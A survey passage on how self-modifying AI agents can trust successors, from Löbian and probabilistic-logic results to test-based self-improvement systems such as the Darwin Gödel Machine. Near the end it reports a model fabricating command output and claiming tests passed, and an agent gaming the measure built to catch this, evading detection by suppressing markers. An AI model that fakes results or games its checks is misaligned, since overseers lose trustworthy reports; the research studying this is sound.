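Kakutani's theorem shows that such an assignment exists, but no program can calculate one if T contains PA. If a program could do so to any desired precision, we could go through all sentences in order and keep either the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first showed to have a positive probability together with those already kept. The result would be a consistent theory that contains PA, settles every sentence and has axioms that a program can recognise. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in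 the stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, rules out any such theory.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the assignment must also give probability zero to the sentence R, "Prob is coherent and satisfies the reflection scheme". An agent therefore cannot gain more self-trust by conditioning on R, since that would require R to have positive probability. A short proof uses the sentence G, "Prob(G) < 1".

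1. *P(G) = 1.* This is the argument above.
2. *R implies that Prob(G) = 1.* T can carry out the same argument about Prob.
3. *R implies "not G".* G is the claim that Prob(G) is below 1.
4. *P(R) = 0.* By line 1, "not G" has probability 0, and R cannot be more probable than something it implies.

The agent is thus certain that R is false, although R is true of its actual probabilities. This false belief may do little harm, because an error smaller than any fraction is enough to make R false. But the agent cannot use R as its reason for trusting a successor of the same design. Commenters on the post asked whether a version of R that tolerates a fixed error would avoid the problem. One recalled that Christiano had an argument that it would not if the error was small, and someone replied with a sketch of the idea and asked for a careful check.

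Fallenstein found in 2014 that the procrastination paradox returns in this logic. The following argument shows how this can happen. Agent n waits if P assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to a later agent pressing the button, and otherwise presses it. Let Bₙ be the statement "agent n or a later agent presses the button".

1. *Suppose that P(Bₙ) is below 0.99 for some n.*
2. *P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.99 too.* Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, so it cannot be more probable.
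3. *P is certain that Prob(Bₙ₊₁) < 0.99.* The reflection scheme guarantees this.
4. *P is certain that agent n presses the button.* This follows from the agent's rule.
5. *P(Bₙ) = 1.* This contradicts line 1.

P(Bₙ) is therefore at least 0.99 for every n. Every agent consults P and waits, so nobody ever presses the button. High confidence, even without certainty, is enough for the agents to put the task off forever, and that confidence is mistaken at every step.

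### Logical induction

A successor often differs from its maker only in having thought for longer, and ordinary probability theory cannot represent that difference. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner would be certain of the digit without calculating it. The paper instead describes a reasoner whose probabilities improve as it thinks.

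The reasoner is a market in which each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true. The price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A slow *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for instance, it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. It must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy must also respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price never makes the trader switch suddenly from buying to selling.

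Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears on the list, every share is worth $1. The trader's profit grows without limit, although it risked only a fixed sum. In general, a trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings are bounded below but not above. These include the values under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The **logical induction criterion** is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

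Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market for any deductive process. The algorithm gives each trader a budget to limit its losses, then merges all the traders into one. Every day it searches for prices at which the merged trader would buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so that it cannot profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders' strategies are continuous. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices, which lets the merged trader gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain never exceeds a dollar.

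Several consequences bear on self-trust, provided that the underlying theory is consistent.

- **Patterns of theorems.** If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market learns to give the n-th one a probability near 1 by day n, however long its proof is. For example, the market comes to expect each Goodstein sequence to end long before PA's proofs arrive. But the statement that all of them end, which PA cannot prove, never reaches probability 1.
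- **Consistency.** A market based on PA learns to expect that no proof of up to f(n) symbols contains a contradiction in PA, for any computable f, however fast it grows. It learns the same about ZFC if ZFC is consistent. The probability of "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Paradoxes.** For the sentence "on day n, my price is below 30 cents", the price approaches 30 cents as n grows. It comes so close that no efficient trader can tell on which side it will fall.

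The market's trust in PA is based on PA's record so far. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, so it does not rule out this kind of confidence.

### The self-trust theorem

The theorem compares the market's beliefs about a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … on day n with its beliefs on a later day f(n).

- A program can write out φₙ in polynomial time.
- f(n) is later than n, and a program can calculate it by the time that day arrives.
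- The thresholds pₙ lie between 0 and 1 and are efficiently computable, possibly from the market's own prices.
- The margins δₙ are positive fractions that a program can also compute in polynomial time.
- The underlying theory is consistent and can describe computations, so its language can refer to the market.

Let Wₙ be a weight that is 0 if the later price P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, rises steadily as the price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and is 1 above that. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the market's expected value on day n. Then

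Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Wₙ),

where ≳ means that the left side may fall below the right side only by an amount that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

Suppose pₙ is 0.95 and the market's expected weight is 0.2, which means roughly a 20 per cent chance that it will later assign φₙ a probability above 0.95. The market then assigns a probability of about 0.19 or more to the case where this happens and φₙ is true. Dividing 0.19 by 0.2 gives 0.95, so the market's current probability for φₙ, given that its later probability will be above 0.95, is roughly 0.95 or more.

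This is close to van Fraassen's principle, but the gradual weight matters. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the later price is at least 50 cents, φₙ is false, so the market on day n gives a probability near 0 to φₙ being true and having such a price. A theorem with a sharp threshold would therefore be false. With a gradual threshold, the market can trust its later beliefs in general and still assign a paradoxical sentence a probability that differs from its later price, conditional on that exact price.

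The theorem gives an agent less than Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) suggest when they describe logical inductors, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". It holds only in the limit, and the authors warn that the known bounds on how fast the errors shrink are poor. A market stays a logical inductor if we change finitely many of its prices, so it could be wildly wrong for its first million days. The theorem is also uninformative about unlikely events. If the market becomes ever more certain that it will never be 95 per cent confident in φₙ, both sides of the inequality approach 0, so the inequality holds whatever the market would conclude if it did become that confident.

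The drug and forgotten-dinner cases cannot arise here, because the later prices come from the same uninterrupted computation and the deductive process never removes a theorem from its list. An agent about to replace its own code has no such guarantee. The paper also notes that its algorithm does not make decisions, so the theorem does not cover a choice of actions or successors.

### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

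For some choices, the step from beliefs to decisions is short. Return to the two pumps, and suppose that a long calculation would show which one is faulty. Another theorem in the 2016 paper concerns any quantity X between 0 and 1 from an efficiently computable series, and any weight w between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on later prices. In the limit,

Eₙ(X × w) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(X) × w).

Let X be 1 if replacing pump 1 is right and 0 otherwise, and let w be the chance that the later self picks pump 1. The equation then means that, in cases where the later self picks pump 1, the market expects that choice to do as well as the later self will expect it to. The same holds for pump 2. Since the later self nearly always picks the pump it rates higher, the market values leaving the choice to the later self at least as highly as choosing now.

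This derivation assumes that the later self randomises when its estimates are almost equal, so that w is continuous. It also assumes that each option has a definite payoff whether or not anyone takes it. Pump 1 is faulty or sound whatever the agent does, and a trader who mispriced it will lose money. But an agent deciding whether to cross a bridge needs to know what would happen if it crossed. If it wrongly thinks that crossing is fatal, it stays where it is, and nothing corrects the mistake because traders who bet on what happens after a crossing get their money back. A logical inductor can therefore have poor beliefs about the options it rejects, even if its beliefs about everything that happens are excellent. This is a serious defect in an agent that has to compare possible successors.

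In 2018 a researcher writing as Diffractor tried to build tiling agents on such foundations. LessWrong's entry on tiling agents lists two of the resulting posts, *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. Neither was a finished solution, as the titles indicate.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Work on **reflective oracles** ignores limits on computing power and studies only self-reference. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1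 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and either answer is therefore allowed.

These oracles were developed from Christiano's probabilistic logic and share its weakness. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and may otherwise choose whether to press it. The only consistent probability is 1 at every step, which is compatible with no agent ever pressing the button.

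Commenters on the post questioned whether the failure matters, since an endless line of agents seems unrealistic and many systems fail on infinite problems. One reply was that a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, so a theory that doesn't yield this conclusion has not captured human reasoning. Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals that sufficiently late actions barely affect. This may exclude goals that people have. A commenter asked whether a wonderful civilisation could last long enough before dying to be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

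Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, uses reflective oracles to adapt AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts what it will observe by weighing every computable hypothesis about its environment, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can interfere with its choice of actions. Wyeth considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms scrambles its decisions. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations and plans only one step ahead, so it can learn that it misbehaves in those rooms and stay out of them.

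The same ability can make an agent distrust itself without cause. In an example that Diffractor suggested to Wyeth, an agent on an island would like to reach another island, would much rather stay than drown, and swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Reaching the other island is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0, so the agent jumps in only if it thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to choose to swim. If it starts out less confident than that, it stays and never discovers that it would have swum. An agent that planned all its actions in advance would jump, but it could not foresee the effects of the radiation.

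Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust removes the problem. Let ψ be the true environment, π the policy that the agent actually follows and ξ the agent's predictions about the whole course of actions and observations. The proposed theorem is that if ψ is deterministic, then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

if ξ ≥ (1 − δ)ψπ, then π comes within ε of the best possible expected reward.

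Under this condition, the agent gives almost full weight to the true account of how its environment and its own policy will unfold together. The theorem assumes this self-trust, and the agent does not derive it.

Wyeth later added a note that the proof is broken and that he does not think the theorem is true as stated, though it may be possible to repair it with a special kind of oracle. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it never takes. In the two-islands example, an agent that always stays can be almost certain that it will stay, and be right, yet still expect to behave arbitrarily badly in the water. To be sure of choosing well, the agent also needs accurate beliefs about what it would do in situations it never enters.

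### Demski's programme on trust

According to LessWrong's list of posts, Abram Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI and seeking funding, and that November he published a call for research partners on tiling. Lectures on tiling agents followed. *Understanding Trust*, his 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport, defines trust so that an agent can trust its successor without proving that the successor's beliefs are true, as long as the agent expects to gain nothing by changing the successor.

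The pump example meets Demski's definition because the successor shares the agent's goal, the agent currently defers to the successor's later probabilities, and the outcome depends only on which pump the successor replaces. The last condition fails when others respond to the successor's code as well as to its actions.

In a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and will take it to town only if its code shows that it will pay $100 on arrival. An agent that maximises expected value would gain nothing by paying once it was in town, so the driver, who can see this, leaves it behind. The agent's later self would have the same goal and accurate beliefs, yet the agent would do better to rewrite itself now into one that pays. By Demski's definition, it does not trust its later self. To do so, it would need a different rule for choosing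 actions, because more accurate probabilities would not help.

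## Self-improvement by testing instead of proof, 2013 to 2026

Demski's definition lets an agent trust its successor without a proof. Most programmers already work without proofs, by trying a change, measuring the results and keeping the change if it helps. If a self-modifying agent can do the same, the Löbian obstacle may never affect it.

### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued in the comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, that human reasoning was so far from running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems that they were an odd place to start. He added that people predict their own behaviour fairly well, and that he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different.

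His other example was program analysis, the field that proves facts about software. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Analysts therefore use methods that return either "it stops" or "unknown". For instance, these methods can prove that a program will leave a loop that lowers a counter by one on each pass and ends when the counter reaches zero. They return "unknown" for some programs that do stop, but they are never wrong when they return "it stops".

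Steinhardt suggested that an agent could likewise consider only rewrites that are easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new code might cause. The list may include moves that never happen, but if none of the listed moves leads to disaster, none of the real ones does either. A program can always check the list because it is finite.

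Benja Fallenstein replied that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. Steinhardt had also proposed accepting any rewrite that comes with a proof of its safety, the rule that work on tiling agents started from. An agent with this rule runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to approve a successor with the same rule. It cannot avoid the obstacle by studying all its descendants' code. In Fallenstein's example, agent 999,999 designs agent 1,000,000 using principles that the first agent does not understand.

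Steinhardt's method would approve some useful successors, such as one that multiplies and adds two numbers before writing them to the registers. The method works when the code itself limits the harm a successor can do. If a successor is safe only because it reasons well, the list of moves it might make will include disastrous ones, and the method will reject it. Steinhardt was not convinced that such cases mattered and asked for concrete examples. Fallenstein could offer only simple models, because nobody knew how to write a program with general intelligence.

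Yudkowsky argued that people never meet the obstacle because they do not know the exact conditions under which they will come to believe something, so they cannot state the general claim about their beliefs that causes the problem. Even a person who could read the code of their own brain would be baffled by it. The obstacle appears in systems that are weaker than human mathematicians but precisely defined. His explanation also suggests that trained neural networks might escape the obstacle, since nobody can state exactly when they will reach a conclusion.

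### The arithmetic of repeated rewrites

Fallenstein's main argument, which was about confidence, used the example of a computer copy of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, checking each one by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy either to lose its original values or to give up early because it could not be sure enough of the next change.

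If each rewrite is 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that n independent rewrites all succeed is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for 1,000 rewrites and less than 0.005 per cent for 10,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites, the agent can accept a risk of failure of only about one in 100,000 each time. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein mentions a risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite, which adds up to at most 1 per cent over a billion rewrites.

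These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the rewrites fail independently. If all 1,000 rewrites rely on the same axiom and nothing else can go wrong, a 99.9 per cent chance that the axiom is true gives the whole series a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Steinhardt's rule for balancing risks against each other, proposed in the discussion of tiling agents, also drops this assumption. Fallenstein accepted that the rule would allow slightly larger risks, but thought the agent would still need extreme confidence in most of its rewrites.

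The calculation also assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the agent notices and reverses 99 of every 100 mistakes before they do lasting harm, the risk per rewrite falls to one in 100,000, and the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without a lasting mistake rises from 37 to 99 per cent.

But an agent can repair its mistakes only if the part that detects them still works. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky considers statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to code that affects how an agent interprets its goals. An agent whose goals had changed might not recognize the change as a mistake. Fallenstein would let an agent use trial and error on its image-processing code, where it can recover from a mistake, but not on the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

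Fallenstein argued that experiments cannot give enough confidence for dangerous changes. The agent needs to know whether an early rewrite will still have good results after its descendants have spread through the solar system, and it cannot simulate that future with its current resources. The only way Fallenstein knew to be extremely confident of such abstract conclusions was to prove them and have a computer check the proofs. This is a good argument that testing is not enough for irreversible changes, but it does not show that the necessary proofs exist. Any proof about the distant future would also need true assumptions about the world, and these come from observation.

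Muehlhauser objected in the interview that formal verification does not scale well to complicated systems. Fallenstein expected future AI systems to be able to verify such systems, since they would not tire of long, tedious proofs. This ability would not get around Löb's theorem, because an agent approving a successor must rely on proofs that nobody has found yet, and a computer can check only existing proofs.

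### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with experiments. They think most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent but confuse another.

Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a large language model and a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. The agent rewrites this program, including the program's instructions to the model, but never changes the model itself. Each round has five steps.

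1. *Choose a parent.* The system keeps an archive of working agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can become a parent.
2. *Suggest a feature.* The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. *Write the new version.* The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. *Test it.* The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts more, up to 200 for the strongest agents.
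5. *Add it to the archive.* Any agent that can still edit code goes in, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems in Python, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to attempt a task several times and pick the best solution.

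The archive mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them and lost the line that led to that agent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad rewrite made later progress harder. When they had the original agent write all the new versions, progress soon slowed, which is evidence that the agents were also getting better at improving themselves.

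Some of the measured gain was probably luck. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Scores usually drop like this when the best of many candidates is chosen on a small test, because the winner is likely to be lucky as well as good. But most of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer language model, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, against 19.0 per cent for the original agent with the same model.

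Zhang and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its results instead of running the command. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers had the system try to fix this fault. They made every real command leave a special marker in the records, so that a marker in the model's own text would expose an imitation. One agent scored 1.67 out of a possible 2 and another scored 2, but the experiment also produced an agent that gamed the measure, raising its score without solving the problem. An agent could easily defeat the measure by stopping the markers from appearing, which would leave no evidence of its inventions. Gaming was more common when the agents could see the code that checked them.

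### Other programs that test their own rewrites

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) uses a simpler loop. The agent with the best results so far reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes the next version. Half of each version's rating comes from its test scores, a quarter from cost and a quarter from speed. Over 15 rewrites, the success rate on a sample of 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 per cent to a peak of 53 per cent.

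Progress was uneven. The 12th version solved 44 per cent of the tasks, the 13th 27 per cent and the 14th 53 per cent. With only 50 tasks, chance typically shifts a score near 50 per cent by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The overall rise is too large to be luck, but the test could not reliably show whether a rewrite that gained 3 or 4 points was an improvement.

Robeyns and colleagues report no deliberate gaming here, but they suggest the agent may have exploited a bias in the tests. The tool it wrote for finding definitions in code worked well partly because most of the test code was in Python. Self-modification helped little on mathematics and science questions. The original agent averaged 76 per cent on two such tests, although one of the language models it used scored 87 and 79 per cent on them without any surrounding program.

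Both projects assume that an agent that programs better is also better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, instead rates an agent by how productive all its descendants are. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, since the proof required in *Goedel Machines* covers all the later changes that a rewrite leads to, but a test can cover only the descendants that already exist. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

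The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it selects parents or maintains its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Statistical guarantees

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use statistical tests to limit the chance that an agent ever accepts a rewrite that is not an improvement. The designer chooses a total risk, say 5 per cent, and divides it among all the tests the agent will run. The first test might be allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of approving such a rewrite, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on. However many tests there are, the risks add up to no more than 5 per cent. But on this schedule the 20th test could allow a risk of only about one in 21 million, so a rewrite would need extremely strong evidence to pass.

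Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a looser limit. Their method, TRUST, caps the expected share of accepted rewrites that make the agent unacceptably worse. In their main experiments, the cap was 30 per cent, and "unacceptably worse" meant a loss of at least 10 percentage points.

TRUST tests a rewrite by placing imaginary bets on it. It starts with $1 and stakes part of its money on each task, at odds that would be fair if the new version were exactly 10 points worse than the old one. If the new version is at least that bad, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. A designer who accepts that risk can approve the rewrite once the money reaches $20.

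Suppose TRUST bets half its money on each of a series of new tasks. If the new version succeeds where the old one fails, the money grows by a factor of 1.61, and if the opposite happens, it halves. Seven wins in a row are enough to approve the new version. A tie multiplies the money by 1.06, so a version that is no better than the old one can also pass if it ties on enough tasks. TRUST makes the test stricter when it reuses tasks, because an agent that has learned from earlier results may do better on those tasks than on new ones.

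Gao and colleagues compared several methods on two language models and three benchmarks. They measured the true effect of each rewrite on a separate set of 300 examples. When the agent kept every change that raised its score on the selection tasks, 45.59 per cent of the accepted rewrites were not improvements. With TRUST, the figure was 2.78 per cent. Of the two versions of Wu and colleagues' approach they tested, one never accepted a rewrite and the other accepted three in 900 rounds.

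Yet careful selection improved the final results only slightly. Averaged over all six model-benchmark combinations, TRUST raised scores by 24.8 percentage points, while keeping every apparent improvement raised them by 23.6 points and did better in two of the six. An agent can accept many bad rewrites and still make progress if later ones make up for the damage, a possibility the 37 per cent calculation leaves out. These experiments provide no evidence about mistakes that an agent cannot undo. For such mistakes, a guarantee that allows up to 30 per cent of accepted rewrites to be seriously harmful is far weaker than the one in 100 billion that Fallenstein had in mind.

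### What a good test result assumes

A test can show that a new version did better on certain tasks without claiming that the agent's reasoning is sound in general. This avoids Löb's theorem, but the agent needs further assumptions to justify a rewrite from the result.

The designer has to assume that the score measures what matters. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could make an agent less safe with each generation. They suggest adding safety to the tests, but their experiment with imaginary commands shows how an agent can pass such a test without becoming safer. Statistical guarantees do not solve this problem, because they only make it more likely that the score has really gone up.

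Future tasks must also resemble the tests. In the discussion of tiling agents, Yudkowsky doubted that statistical testing could provide a lasting guarantee, since every change of circumstances would break it. A commenter replied that not all statistical tests require independent cases drawn from the same source. TRUST partly supports this, since its guarantee allows each rewrite to depend on the results of earlier tests. But it still assumes that all the tasks come from one fixed population. A self-improving agent may leave that population by becoming able to do things that nobody thought to test.

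Finally, the agent has to interpret its results correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' example of imaginary test results, the language model then concluded that it had fixed the problem it was working on. An agent that relied on such reports to approve its own rewrites would accept too many.

People can check the results instead. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want human researchers to work with AI systems at every stage of research, including designing and analyzing experiments. Human checking makes the agent's self-trust less important, but only while people can understand the changes they are judging.

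An agent without such help would eventually have to judge its own tests. It could check whether a proposed test agreed with the old one on past cases, but when they disagreed, it would have to decide which was right using its own judgement, which the tests were supposed to check. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. Yudkowsky proposed something similar for the Gödel machine in 2004. Both proposals have the drawback that the agent can no longer improve every part of itself.
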